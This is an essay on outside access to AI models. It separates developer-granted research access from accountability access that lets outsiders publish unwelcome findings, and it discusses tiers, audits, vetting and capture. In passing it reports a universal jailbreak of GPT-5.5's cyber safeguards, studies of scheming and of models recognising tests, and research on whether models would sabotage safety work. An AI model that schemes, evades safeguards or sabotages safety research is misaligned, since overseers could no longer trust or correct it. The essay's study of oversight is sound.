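# Research access and accountability access to AI models

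## Two purposes of outside access to AI models

Outside access to an AI model is any arrangement that lets people who do not work for the model's developer examine it. The developer is the company that trains the model and controls access to it, such as OpenAI for the models behind ChatGPT or Anthropic for Claude. Most of the strongest models run only on computers their developers control. Customers can send questions and receive answers, but the company keeps the weights, the enormous set of numbers that make up the model. Some developers publish their weights, and anyone with enough hardware can study those models without asking permission. For other models, what an outsider can see depends largely on what the developer agrees to show.

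Outsiders want access to AI models for two purposes. Research access is access that a developer grants for scientific work, usually done in cooperation with it. Accountability access lets outsiders check a developer's claims or conduct and publish the result even if the developer objects. The two are easy to confuse because both may involve the same tools and sometimes the same people. The forum post *Model access for third-parties* groups external safety researchers and third-party auditors together as "outsiders" and considers how far their access lags behind that of a company's own staff. This comparison is useful for measuring how deep the access is, but it omits the terms on which access is granted. An auditor who has an employee's tools but no right to publish cannot hold the company to account, though a reporter with an ordinary user account sometimes can.

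### What outsiders can examine, and how they get in

With black-box access, the examiner sends inputs to a model and sees only its outputs. White-box access adds the model's internals, such as its weights and its activations (the intermediate numbers it computes as it processes an input). In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) put a grey-box level between the two, which gives partial views such as the probabilities the model assigned to each possible next word. They count fine-tuning (training the model further on chosen examples) as part of full white-box access.

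Black-box access can still go well beyond what the public gets. A developer can give testers a version of the model that does not refuse requests, or switch off the filters around it. It can also show them the chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. Apollo Research (2026), an organisation that tests models for covert misbehaviour, reads that text for signs that a model has recognised that it is being tested. The amount of time testers get also matters. Apollo and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Charnock and colleagues.

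Access can also extend to earlier versions of a model and to its training data. A checkpoint is a saved version of a model from one point in its training, and a researcher with several checkpoints can see when a behaviour appeared, or whether safety training removed it. In Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI reported that outside assessors had received early checkpoints of its o3 model as well as the final launch candidates. Training data is harder to get. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, part of an index that scores companies on disclosure, gave OpenAI 0 for explaining how it acquires its data.

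Many claims concern the company rather than the model. If a company states that its safety staff can delay a launch, auditors might be able to verify this through minutes and interviews, but not by inspecting the model's weights. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) therefore argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that auditors should be able to see governance records, interview staff and learn how the company allocates its computing power, in proportion to what the audit covers.

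Outsiders can get all this material through roughly five channels. A public account needs no permission beyond the terms of service. A researcher programme gives more access to applicants the developer accepts; SCALE Initiative's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* describes broadly this kind of cooperation between a Stanford University group and OpenAI, to measure how AI affects learning over time. Under a contract, an outside organisation tests a particular model, often before release. Brundage and colleagues note that the public rarely sees the terms of such contracts, and that developers can influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. A newer variant is the embedded evaluator, who belongs to an outside organisation but works inside the developer with access to internal systems. Finally, a law or a court can compel access.

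The level of access tends to depend on the type of auditor. In *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) match types of auditor to their typical access: white-box for a company's own teams, grey-box for trusted third parties, grey-box or white-box for regulators, and black-box for external researchers, civil society and users. The mapping is rough, and they stress that the categories overlap. Except for regulators, auditors further from the company typically have less access.

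### Structured access and its tiers

Toby Shevlane's *Structured access* (2022) set out an alternative to publishing AI systems openly: the developer keeps the system and controls how others use it. The controls are meant to prevent harmful use and to stop users from getting around the restrictions by modifying or reverse-engineering the system. A developer working this way can give approved researchers deeper access and cut off users who misbehave. The scheme was a response to concern about misuse, and sorting people by how much the developer trusts them makes sense for that purpose.

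For *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) reviewed published papers and interviewed twelve researchers, some of whom had dropped lines of work because they could not get access to suitable models. They sorted access into five categories: sampling outputs, fine-tuning, inspecting internals, modifying internals, and background material such as training data and snapshots. They propose a research interface with "differentiated access", which would give many people shallow access and more trusted users deeper access, perhaps after they sign confidentiality agreements. They argue that nobody should get more access than their project needs. Even this interface would exclude weights and activations, which they considered too sensitive.

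Bucknall and Trager suggest that a board independent of the company's own research could rule on applications, but they concede that somebody would still have to decide what counts as research and how to choose applicants fairly. They also note that researchers who receive sensitive information may be unable to publish results that rely on it. A scientist can weigh that restriction before applying, but it may defeat the purpose of access for someone who is checking the company's claims.

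Later papers added to the lists. *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (2023) added data on a system's effects from sources other than the developer. *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance* (2024) described "access groups" ranging from company staff through governments and trusted auditors to research communities and the general public. Developers mostly kept the power to decide who got access. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) found that the EU's AI Act did not spell out minimum conditions for outside scrutiny, while the UK and the US had only non-binding proposals. *Key Takeaways on the Challenges in Frontier AI Governance*, which the British security think tank RUSI produced after an event in May 2026, still described access as fragmented and largely dependent on private companies.

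### Five questions to ask of an arrangement

Depth alone therefore does not show which purpose an arrangement can serve. Five questions about its terms do better.

| Question | Research access | Accountability access |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who admits the examiner? | The developer, by invitation or application | A body other than the developer, or nobody, because the examiner needs no permission |
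| Who sets the question? | The developer and the researchers together | The examiner |
| Who can end the access? | The developer, more or less at will | No one because of the findings; only a breach of rules agreed beforehand ends it early |
| Who controls publication? | Both sides; the developer reviews drafts and can ask for delays or cuts | The examiner, though the developer may have a narrow redaction right |
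| What follows an unwelcome finding? | Private discussion, a fix, perhaps another joint study | Publication, a public reply from the developer, and an outside check of any fix |

A redaction right is a developer's contractual right to have material removed from an evaluator's report before publication. It can be compatible with accountability if it covers only real secrets.

Few arrangements today meet everything in the right-hand column, including many whose stated purpose is accountability. In *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), OpenAI defined third-party assessments as evaluations that confirm safety claims or add evidence about them. That is an accountability purpose, but OpenAI invites the experts who do the assessments. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reported that in September 2026 the company also published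 four areas and seven principles that it wants outside assessors to work to, and asked for time to fix findings before publication. Such a delay is much easier to defend when early publication would give attackers a working method than when the finding is merely embarrassing.

People most often forget the last row of the table, but a case from spring 2026 shows why it belongs there. AISI tested the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and in six hours found a universal jailbreak, a way of getting past the protections that stop people from using the model for cyberattacks. OpenAI changed the safeguards and reported that its own tests confirmed the fix. But Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that AISI could not properly test the final configuration. Publishing the jailbreak finding was much better than keeping it secret, but the public then had only OpenAI's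 word that the problem was fixed. This kind of gap can arise without bad faith when outside testers are not guaranteed a chance to retest.

AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter signed by more than 100 people, asks for terms much closer to the right-hand column. It asks that evaluators keep full editorial control, with a time-limited redaction process, and be protected against retaliation. It does not ask that anyone other than the company choose the evaluator, so its terms for admission remain close to those of research access. The signatories regard embedding as a complement to broader access for independent researchers.

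### Audits and adversaries

Some of the vocabulary comes from auditing. An audit compares what a product or company does with a stated expectation. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) sets out the conventional division of audits into three types for AI. In a first-party audit, a company examines its own products. In a second-party audit, a customer, or someone the customer hires, examines a supplier, typically to check whether it has kept to the contract, as when a city tests facial-recognition software it has ordered. In a third-party audit, the examiner is neither the developer nor its contractor or customer.

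Everyday usage is looser. Raji and colleagues observe that some people also speak of a third-party audit when a company hires a consultant to examine it, and that investigations by journalists and academics do not conventionally count as audits. A report labeled "third-party" may therefore come from a firm that the developer chose and paid, while a far more independent newspaper investigation may not carry that label.

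The word "adversarial" causes similar confusion. An adversarial auditor is an examiner whose interests may conflict with the developer's and who does not rely on its goodwill. The term describes the auditor's relationship to the developer, whereas adversarial testing, or red-teaming, is a technique in which the tester tries to make a model misbehave, for instance by disguising a forbidden request. A developer's employees and closest partners do this routinely. AISI spent six hours testing GPT-5.5 this way, but that did not make it OpenAI's adversary. A consumer group that asks a chatbot ordinary questions about medicines and compares the answers with the company's advertising is an adversarial auditor, even though it does not try to make the model misbehave.

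The investigation of COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, is an example of such a relation. Reporters at ProPublica argued that the tool wrongly flagged Black defendants as high-risk more often than others. The developer replied that the scores satisfied a different standard of fairness, calibration, which roughly means that a given score corresponds to the same rate of reoffending in each group. Vadlamani and colleagues point out that two analyses of the same data can conflict in this way when nobody has specified the criterion. ProPublica and the developer never had to agree on a text, and outsiders could examine both arguments.

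### The same terms, applied to a study and a news story

A university group might examine a developer's model to find out whether a training method meant to make it honest has only taught it to hide deception better. A newspaper might examine the same developer's chatbot to find out whether it is as safe for children as the company publicly claims. Both projects have real counterparts. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) describes a 2025 joint study by Apollo and OpenAI of how well OpenAI's methods reduce scheming, a model's covert pursuit of goals that its developers did not intend. In August 2026, OpenAI published its first dedicated under-18 evaluations with an update to GPT-5.6. These evaluations measure the model's behaviour against safety standards for teenagers.

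The university group can do only part of its work from outside. It needs checkpoints from before and after the honesty training, access to the activations, and probably help from an engineer who remembers what went into the training data. The developer will share checkpoints and activations only with people it trusts not to leak them, so it can reasonably require an application, a confidentiality agreement and a review of the draft for secrets. Choosing the research question together helps, because the developer's staff know which experiments the training records can support. Sharing the test prompts lets both sides rerun results that look odd. If the model has learnt to conceal, the developer has its own reasons to want to know, and it can retrain the model and let the group test again.

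The newspaper could not check the developer effectively on those terms. The developer would learn from the application that a story was coming, and could reject the application. A jointly agreed question would probably end up close to what the company already measures. OpenAI, for example, runs its safety evaluations at the models' lowest reasoning settings to capture the vast majority of use. That choice is defensible, but a reporter may want to know what happens when a fourteen-year-old selects a higher setting. A developer that has seen the newspaper's test prompts can also fix the model's responses to those prompts without fixing the underlying weakness. There are technical ways to avoid this last problem. MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot in which, as three Google DeepMind researchers put it, "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts".

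Control over publication probably does the most damage, because it changes what readers can infer when no bad story appears. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a test like the newspaper's would expose a false safety claim four times in five and would never raise a false alarm. If the paper publishes freely, the probability that no bad story appears is 1 when the claim is true and 0.2 when it is false, so silence favours the claim by five to one. If the developer blocks nine out of ten bad stories, the probability of silence when the claim is false rises to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.92, and the ratio falls to about 1.09 to one. Readers then learn almost nothing from silence, even though the reporters ran the same test equally well.

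The deeper access that the university group needs would be of little use to the newspaper. Charnock and colleagues note that the guardrails on a public product can hide what a model is capable of, which hinders anyone measuring dangerous capabilities. The newspaper is testing those guardrails, so it needs the product as a child would use it. Ordinary accounts and a careful log of dates and model versions would be enough for most of this work. To check the company's published scores as well, it would need the developer's test questions and grading rules. It owes the developer a chance to correct factual errors before it publishes. Brundage and colleagues recommend the same for formal audits, provided that the company gains no undue influence over the conclusions.

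### Mixed cases

Many arrangements fall between the university group's and the newspaper's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes one. The company gives public accountability as its reason for opening its systems to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, and METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. Publication brings the arrangement closer to accountability access, but Anthropic decided whom to let in, which brings it closer to research access.

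One organisation can also serve both purposes. AISI, which exposed the weakness in OpenAI's safeguards, has also studied whether models would sabotage safety research. *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* describes that work as part of an ongoing collaboration with Anthropic. Apollo, OpenAI's research partner in 2025, proposed in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that evaluators inside AI companies should verify or falsify the developers' safety claims and report publicly. The five questions therefore need to be answered for each agreement separately, whatever the organisation's name or reputation.

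Even a commissioned evaluator can keep some of the newspaper's freedom. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* page lists its evaluations of developers' models with a short finding for each. The key finding listed for a checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, is that Apollo declined to provide any formal assessment. The entry gives no reason, but it shows that the developer could not count on a favourable verdict.

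## Why access granted on trust tends to exclude critics

Developers usually grant access beyond an ordinary user account only to people they trust. Critics argue that this filters out the people most likely to find fault, even if nobody at the company intends it. Those who are admitted will want access again, so they steer away from findings that might lead the developer to refuse them. Others, such as a reporter known for hostile coverage, expect a refusal and never apply.

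These filters multiply, so obstacles that don't look severe individually can have a large combined effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a likely critic has a 50% chance of applying, a 50% chance of getting in after applying, and a 70% chance of pursuing and publishing a damaging finding once inside. The chance that the finding reaches the public is then 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.7, or about 18%. For a friendlier researcher with a 90% chance at each stage, it is 73%.

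The evidence for this argument is uneven. Companies' own rules show that they select applicants by affiliation and purpose, and that access expires. It is much less certain that the prospect of renewal changes what researchers publish, because the evidence for that is mostly testimony and inference. People who never apply can't be counted because they leave no record.

### With the company's consent, or without it

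Raji and colleagues wrote *Outsider Oversight* a few months before ChatGPT came out, and most of their examples come from American hiring software, facial recognition and online advertising. They call overseers internal if they are employees or contractors of the company under examination, and external if they are not. External overseers may have no direct access to the system, and can look into matters other than compliance.

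Auditors who work with a company's consent get access on its terms. When the hiring-software firm Pymetrics underwent a "cooperative audit", it helped frame the audit's questions. An audit of HireVue, which sells automated job interviews, covered the documentation of a single assessment and included no independent evaluation of the company's data or models. HireVue also handled the publicity for the results. Social scientists who tried to work with Facebook met delays, incomplete data and no clear guide to what the data meant.

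Auditors who work without a company's consent may face legal threats. Facebook sent a cease-and-desist letter to New York University researchers studying how it delivers ads. Instagram threatened the German group AlgorithmWatch with legal action, and the facial-recognition company Clearview AI subpoenaed civil society watchdogs. A company can also obstruct testing without legal action, for example by putting up a paywall or forbidding tests in its terms of service.

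Raji and colleagues consider lack of access the most significant weakness in AI auditing. They also criticize lawmakers for considering too few kinds of auditor. In their reading, the EU's Digital Services Act gave outside access only to academics, and American bills relied on an understaffed federal agency. They would also let public interest groups, law firms and journalists qualify as certified auditors, because academics tend to pursue questions that are new to their field, which may not be the ones affected people need answered.

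This evidence shows that auditors a company doesn't welcome must choose between accepting terms that may weaken the audit and taking a legal risk. It doesn't measure whether companies refuse critics more often than friendly researchers.

### Whom developers admit

In early 2024, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, by Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, compared the published policies of seven companies on eight criteria. The systems it covered, such as GPT-4 and Claude 2, are long out of date, so the results are historical. In the table, a legal safe harbour is a promise not to sue over good-faith research within set limits.

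| Criterion in early 2024 | Met | Partly met | Not met |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public programming interface or open weights | OpenAI, Google, Meta, Cohere | None | Anthropic, Inflection, Midjourney |
| Access deeper than final outputs | Meta | OpenAI | Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Midjourney, Cohere |
| Access for researchers | OpenAI, Meta, Cohere | Anthropic | Google, Inflection, Midjourney |
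| Rewards for reporting security bugs | OpenAI, Google, Meta | None | Anthropic, Inflection, Midjourney, Cohere |
| Legal safe harbour | None | OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Cohere | Google, Inflection, Midjourney |
| Explains how it enforces its usage rules | OpenAI, Anthropic | None | Google, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney, Cohere |
| Gives users a reason for enforcement | None | Google, Inflection | OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Midjourney, Cohere |
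| Offers an appeal | None | OpenAI, Inflection, Midjourney | Google, Anthropic, Meta, Cohere |

Meta gets its mark for researcher access because it had released the weights of Llama 2. Cohere's mark is doubtful because the appendix explaining the ratings does not list Cohere among the companies with researcher access.

Longpre and colleagues report a "strong impression" that knowing people at OpenAI helped applicants get into its programmes. Applicants without connections might hear nothing, or be rejected without a reason. The researchers acknowledge that a backlog of applications and too few staff may explain part of this. Their account gives reason to suspect favouritism but doesn't measure it, since it draws on informal conversations among the co-authors and their colleagues, who wanted the companies to change their policies.

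The main programmes now have clearer rules, which settle part of the question. According to OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ*, applicants must have a current affiliation with a university or another research organisation, or come from a nonprofit that conducts research. A campaign group that does its own studies can therefore apply if it is a nonprofit. Journalists are not on the list, though a nonprofit newsroom might argue that its investigations count as research. OpenAI checks that applicants are genuine and that their proposals fit the programme's research priorities. Those priorities include misuse, fairness and effects on society, which leave room for critical research. OpenAI also promises to email applicants once it has reviewed their applications, which would address the complaint about silence.

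Google's *Accelerate discovery with Gemini for Research* restricts the company's academic programme to people affiliated with academic institutions or academic research organisations, which excludes an ordinary newsroom or campaign group. Google also states that access and credits are "granted and removed at Google's discretion".

Anthropic's main programme offers free credits for a specific purpose, AI safety and alignment research, where alignment means getting models to pursue the goals their developers intend. An independent check of a safety claim might qualify, but an investigation into misleading advertising probably would not. In earlier instructions, *How can I access the Claude API for alignment research purposes?*, Anthropic asked applicants for their institution, professional profiles and links to their most relevant alignment research. Requests like these favour people already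 in the field. Anthropic's *Prioritising research on risks posed by AI* describes the recipients of the company's special research access as "safety- and societal impacts-minded researchers". The company had given such people access in select cases since 2022, before Claude was on sale.

Other schemes have less to do with accountability. The Anthropic Fellows programme has paid and mentored more than 200 people since early 2025 to work on some of the company's own highest-priority safety questions. OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* is open to fields ranging from biology to physics, but not to law or the social sciences. That scheme helps academics use ChatGPT in their research, so the omission is weak evidence of how OpenAI treats people who want to study ChatGPT itself.

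A refusal from one of the credit programmes may matter less than it seems, because a rejected critic can often buy the same access. OpenAI's grant is worth at most $1,000 and covers only models that are already public. Anthropic tells scientists that they can open an account and use Claude through its programming interface without contacting the company first. Critics who pay for access can still lose it if the bill gets too large or the company suspends the account.

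Selection has a greater effect when access is not for sale, because a group that is not invited cannot buy it. In November 2026 OpenAI began admitting outside assessors to work inside the company. They came from four AI safety and research organisations, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* lists two government bodies and METR among the outside evaluators the company has worked with. None of those three is a newsroom or a campaign group, although the list is not exhaustive.

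There is direct evidence that companies choose who gets access and that their criteria exclude whole professions, but much less evidence that they reject people for their opinions. Google's own page provides one small counterexample to the idea that they do. It quotes Diyi Yang describing work that tests how easily pop-up windows distract Gemini. Yang co-authored *A Safe Harbor*, which criticised the industry's access policies, and this evidently did not make Yang unwelcome at Google. But rules about affiliation can exclude critics without anyone reading their views, because many people who investigate companies for a living work at newspapers and campaign groups.

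### What dependence does to the people inside

OpenAI's credits expire after a year and the company does not extend them, so researchers who want more must submit a new application with details of how their research has progressed. They might naturally wonder how a damaging paper will affect that application.

This worry is central to what scholars call structural capture. Whittaker (2021), in *The Steep Cost of Capture*, argues that the celebrated AI advances of the previous decade came mainly from data and computing power concentrated in a few large companies. Academics who want to do similar work therefore need those companies. Whittaker argues that this puts critical researchers and advocates, inside and outside universities, in a "treacherous position." The pressure is structural because no one has to censor researchers, who can see for themselves which findings might endanger their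 access.

A researcher has a reason to stay quiet when the expected loss from publishing exceeds the benefit. The expected loss is p × V, where p is the amount by which the researcher thinks publication raises the chance of losing access, and V is the value of that access over the best alternative. For a $1,000 grant, even p = 0.5 gives an expected loss of only $500. For a group whose $2 million annual programme depends on one developer's internal systems, p = 0.05 gives $100,000. These figures are invented, but they suggest that the deepest access creates the most pressure to stay quiet. Because p is the researcher's own estimate, the pressure can exist even if the developer has never punished anyone.

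The clearest documented cases of suppression involve employees. According to Raji and colleagues, Google dismissed researchers and blocked their critiques of large language models, and Facebook reportedly suppressed its own researchers' warnings about bias and misinformation. An employer has far more power over its staff than a developer has over a visiting academic, so these cases are weaker evidence that outside researchers hold back. Longpre and colleagues discuss outsiders more directly, writing that testers have an incentive to choose milder subjects, such as text instead of more provocative images, because they cannot predict how companies will react. This claim again rests on informal discussions.

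Evaluators also have reasons to report problems. An evaluator that never finds anything wrong soon loses credibility, and a developer that drops an evaluator after a critical report risks bad publicity. Some evaluators publish unwelcome findings even though they depend on developers for access, as AISI did with its jailbreak of GPT-5.5, but published findings don't show how many others were withheld.

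### Control over the test and control over the means

In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) ask who controls the resources an evaluation depends on, such as computing power, test data, money and access to the models. The four parts of their framework, PAAI, are power, access, adequacy and independence.

Power consists of design authority, which is the power to decide what to test and how to score it, and infrastructure authority, which is control over the resources. Access means the terms on which evaluators can use those resources, including for how long. An evaluation is adequate if it is rigorous enough for its purpose and suits the place where people will use the system. Independence is the ability to choose a target, run the test, publish the result and carry on without anyone's approval. A foundation grant counts as the evaluator's own resource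 because the funder cannot withdraw it at will during the funded period, but free credits from a technology company do not give the same control.

Adan and colleagues applied the framework to twelve African evaluation projects from November 2022 to December 2025, chosen from more than 200 candidate sources. Three researchers independently classified each project from public documents, then settled their disagreements.

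| Who controlled the design | Who controlled the infrastructure | Projects | Independence of the African participants |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outsiders | Outsiders | Multilingual joint safety test | None |
| Outsiders | Outsiders | Georgia Tech study of medical chatbots; Barcelona study of fetal ultrasound | Not assessed |
| Shared | Outsiders | Kenya's part in a joint test of AI agents | Minimal |
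| African team | Outsiders | Uhura, AfroBench and IrokoBench, which test models in African languages | Partial |
| African team | Partly the African team | InkubaLM, a small language model | Partial |
| African team | African team | Sunbird AI's speech recognition study; SAfriSenti, on sentiment in tweets | High |
| African team | No model access used | Kenyan critique of a medical benchmark; Rwandan review of AI in universities | Only over their own analysis |

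No project that controlled its design but not its infrastructure had more than partial independence. The authors concede that their definitions build in some of this connection, since they count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence. But their coding rules build in more of it. They define partial independence as control over design and publication combined with reliance on infrastructure that someone can withdraw, so a project in that position could hardly have scored higher. The finding is therefore better read as a description of how often evaluators end up in this position than as evidence of what causes independence.

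Uhura, designed by the African research community Masakhane, tested OpenAI and Anthropic models using free credits from OpenAI, and several of its co-authors worked for OpenAI. The team published independently, but it could see only the models' outputs, and a provider could have ended the work by closing an account. Kenyan authors criticised HealthBench, OpenAI's medical benchmark, for relying on expert opinion over stronger evidence and for neglecting tropical diseases. They needed only OpenAI's published documents, so they were free to criticise it, but they could not test the alternative they proposed.

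Sunbird and SAfriSenti achieved high independence without much money. Sunbird used about 20 hours on high-end processors, and the South African universities behind SAfriSenti relied on their own computers and paid cloud services. However, Sunbird trained the models it evaluated and SAfriSenti adapted existing ones, so neither had to ask a company for internal access to a closed commercial system. Evaluators can be independent on a small budget when they choose models they can run themselves, but this is little help to someone investigating Claude or ChatGPT.

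Adan and colleagues then looked at three joint model-testing exercises by government AI safety institutes, held in November 2024, February 2025 and July 2025. They recorded the role of each of the ten member institutes in each exercise, which gave 29 records because the United States missed the last one. The institutes that led an exercise also ran the models. Kenya and Canada have no documented model runs in any exercise. In July, Kenya wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, but Singapore's institute ran them on its own platform and supplied the scoring guides. The automated scoring was least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, so the Kenyans were well placed to notice its errors but did not control it.

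Canada is rich, so poverty alone probably does not explain the division of labour. The documents do not show whether either country wanted a larger role. As far as anyone knows, nobody in these exercises was trying to keep a critic out. Some participants still depended on others to run their tests, and goodwill from the organisation that holds the infrastructure does not remove that dependence.

The companies' terms make it hard for evaluators to plan ahead. Adan and colleagues found no programme offering long-term access with automatic renewal among those the African projects used. They also found no published rules from the commercial providers on what researchers may publish. This may be slightly too harsh on OpenAI, which tells applicants to read its sharing and publication policy. According to Longpre and colleagues, that policy welcomes outside evaluation of the company's products,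 including their weaknesses. They emailed OpenAI to ask how research exemptions worked under its usage rules and received no answer.

### The people who never apply

Evidence about researchers who stay away is limited because they rarely appear in the data. Longpre and colleagues warn that their sample leaves out researchers who decided against safety work, lacked access or feared legal liability. Any survey of programme participants also omits such people, and so would a company's file of rejected applications.

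The inference is still reasonable, because people seldom spend days on an application that the rules forbid. Google's restriction of access to academics must therefore deter reporters from applying. Where the rules are vaguer, people rely on what they hear from others. Longpre and colleagues observe that many researchers wait for others to go first and then copy their practices. If the early applicants all have friends at the company, others may conclude that they need friends there too.

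People may stay out of an access programme even when the company has not turned them away. A reporter who does not want to reveal a story to the company, for example, may find the programme useless and prefer an ordinary account.

Better evidence would not be hard to collect. Developers could publish the number of applications and approvals for each type of applicant, with the reasons for refusal. Researchers could submit matched proposals that differ only in whether the applicant has criticised the company, as in studies of discrimination in hiring. This would test selection directly, but it would mean deceiving the people who read the applications. To find those who never apply, researchers would need to survey journalists, campaigners and academics outside the programmes.

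### The developers' case for vetting

Developers have serious reasons to check who gets access, the most pressing of which is misuse. A version of a model that answers every request is as useful to someone planning a cyberattack as it is to an auditor. A criminal can write a plausible research proposal, and an honest tester's prompts can look just like an attacker's. Longpre and colleagues, who want wider access, acknowledge that the main difficulty in protecting researchers from account bans is telling them apart from attackers without great cost.

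Anthropic's restrictions on scientists suggest that this concern is more than an excuse for avoiding scrutiny. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* states that its Claude Fable models block professional queries in biology and drug development because the same knowledge could cause harm. Anthropic restricts these customers even though it wants to help them, and it is setting up a programme with the US government so that life scientists can use stronger models. Its *Usage Policy* also describes programmes, including one for cybersecurity, through which users can apply for adjusted safeguards in certain high-risk fields.

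Trade secrets are another reason. Somebody who works inside a developer may learn how it trains its models, what data it uses and which experiments failed. A competitor would pay well for this information, and the developer cannot take it back once it is out. Evaluators may also work with the developer's rivals. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (October 2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish, out of concern that findings might reveal such secrets.

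A rival can also copy some of a model's abilities without stealing anything from inside the company. It sends the model a very large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers, a process called distillation. Research access can make this easier, because researchers often want higher usage limits and more information with each answer, such as the probabilities of different words. A big automated audit may look much like distillation in the developer's logs.

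Outside access can also put users' privacy at risk. Some claims, such as how often a chatbot gives dangerous advice in practice, are hard to check without real conversations. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and debts, and removing the names from a conversation does not always hide who wrote it. Users who accepted a company's privacy terms did not necessarily agree to let a newspaper read their messages. If an outsider leaked the conversations, the leak would harm the users, and the company would take much of the blame.

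Affiliation is a crude but useful check against these dangers. A university can discipline its staff, require secure storage and answer for what went wrong, whereas an unaffiliated applicant may disappear. Developers also can't always separate an applicant's trustworthiness from their opinions. Someone who has publicly argued that a company should not exist might feel justified in leaking its secrets, and it would be odd to forbid the company to consider that risk.

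### Screening for security without screening for viewpoint

The risks of misuse, theft, copying and breaches of privacy justify checks on an applicant's identity, security and past conduct, but not a preference for applicants who think well of the company. If a rejected application would have succeeded had the applicant's earlier work praised the company instead of criticising it, the company was screening for viewpoint.

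OpenAI's criteria combine the two kinds of check. Confirming that applicants and their institutions are genuine guards against fraud and applies equally to critics and admirers. Asking whether a proposal fits the company's research priorities is a judgement about its subject. That is reasonable for a $1,000 grant, since no company has to fund investigations of itself. It becomes a problem if the company cites the resulting research as evidence that it is open to scrutiny, or uses the same criterion to decide who may see its internal systems. Anthropic reserves "sole discretion" over who receives its science credits, which is also normal for a prize but would be unsuitable for deciding who may carry out an audit.

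Most of the dangers have remedies that work whether the auditor is friendly or hostile to the developer. Identity checks and a secure workplace reduce misuse. A developer can watch for bulk copying and forbid auditors to train models on what they collect. To protect private conversations, an auditor can run an agreed analysis on the developer's computers and take away only the totals. Every established audit system that Raji and colleagues surveyed gives auditors some access to confidential information. The US government's long-running test of facial recognition protects companies' models by having the companies run them through a special interface. Raji and colleagues propose withdrawing an auditor's credentials for serious violations, such as selling a company's information to its competitors, using the data for other purposes or neglecting security.

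The amount of screening should also depend on what the auditor will see. Someone who tests a public chatbot through an ordinary account learns no more about trade secrets than any customer could, and reads nobody else's conversations. Someone who inspects the weights or works inside the company could do much more damage. The developers' case is therefore strongest for the deep access that few journalists need, and quite weak as a reason for suspending a reporter who has asked a public product awkward questions.

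A critic who might leak confidential information out of conviction is a hard case. Past conduct, such as whether the person has broken a confidentiality agreement, is a fairer guide than their opinions. The developer should apply the same test to an evaluator who may soon take a job with a competitor. But a developer that wants to keep a critic out can usually find a security reason, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether it is real or a pretext. It would help if developers gave written reasons for each refusal and allowed appeals to someone outside the company who is permitted to see the confidential evidence.

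## How much access a given claim requires

To check a claim, an auditor needs access to whatever would look different if the claim were false. Sometimes that is only the model's answers, which anyone with an account can collect. Other times it is the model's internal workings, or the company's records of how it trained and used the model. *Facilitate Appropriate Access to AI Systems For Evaluation* (2024), from the US government agency NTIA, likewise accepts that some evaluations are possible without a developer's help, while others need access. The pairings of claims and access below are rough.

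| Claim | Access that could settle it |
| --- | --- |
| The model approves two groups of applicants at similar rates | Ordinary queries, in sufficient number |
| The model never gives out a certain kind of dangerous advice | Queries to disprove it; internals, details of the safeguards and plenty of time to support it |
| The answers an auditor receives come from the model that customers use | Internals, or a comparison with the answers that ordinary accounts receive |
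| Training did not reward the model for deceiving people | Training data and earlier checkpoints |
| The company monitors all its own uses of the model | Logs and internal procedures |

### When counting answers is enough

Suppose a bank uses a model to approve or reject loans, and the model's developer claims it approves men and women at the same rate. An auditor can test this by sending the model applications and counting the approvals. When approval rates are near 50%, each decision has a variance of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. With n applications per group, the standard error of the difference between the two rates is √(0.25/n + 0.25/n), or √(0.5/n).

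With 400 applications per group, the standard error of the measured difference is √(0.5/400), or about 3.5 percentage points. By the usual 5% standard of significance, the auditor reports a gap if the measured difference exceeds 1.96 standard errors, or about 7 points. If the true gap is 10 points, the auditor will detect it roughly 80% of the time. This probability is called the power of the test. With only 100 applications per group, the power falls to about 29%. Detecting a 5-point gap with 80% power takes about 1,600 applications per group, because halving the gap quadruples the number needed.

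Looking inside the model would add little here, because the claim is about its decisions. The auditor needs realistic applications and the version of the model that the bank uses. The auditor could use fewer applications by sending each one twice with only the applicant's sex changed, but this would test a narrower claim. That test could miss a model that rejects many women because of something associated with sex, such as a career break.

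Charnock and colleagues point out that evaluators need fewer samples if they can see the probabilities the model assigned to its possible next words, which requires slightly deeper access. For example, if a model approves a borderline application half the time, an auditor who sees only its decisions must submit the application repeatedly to discover this, while one who sees the probabilities can learn it from one query.

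### Three simulated audits

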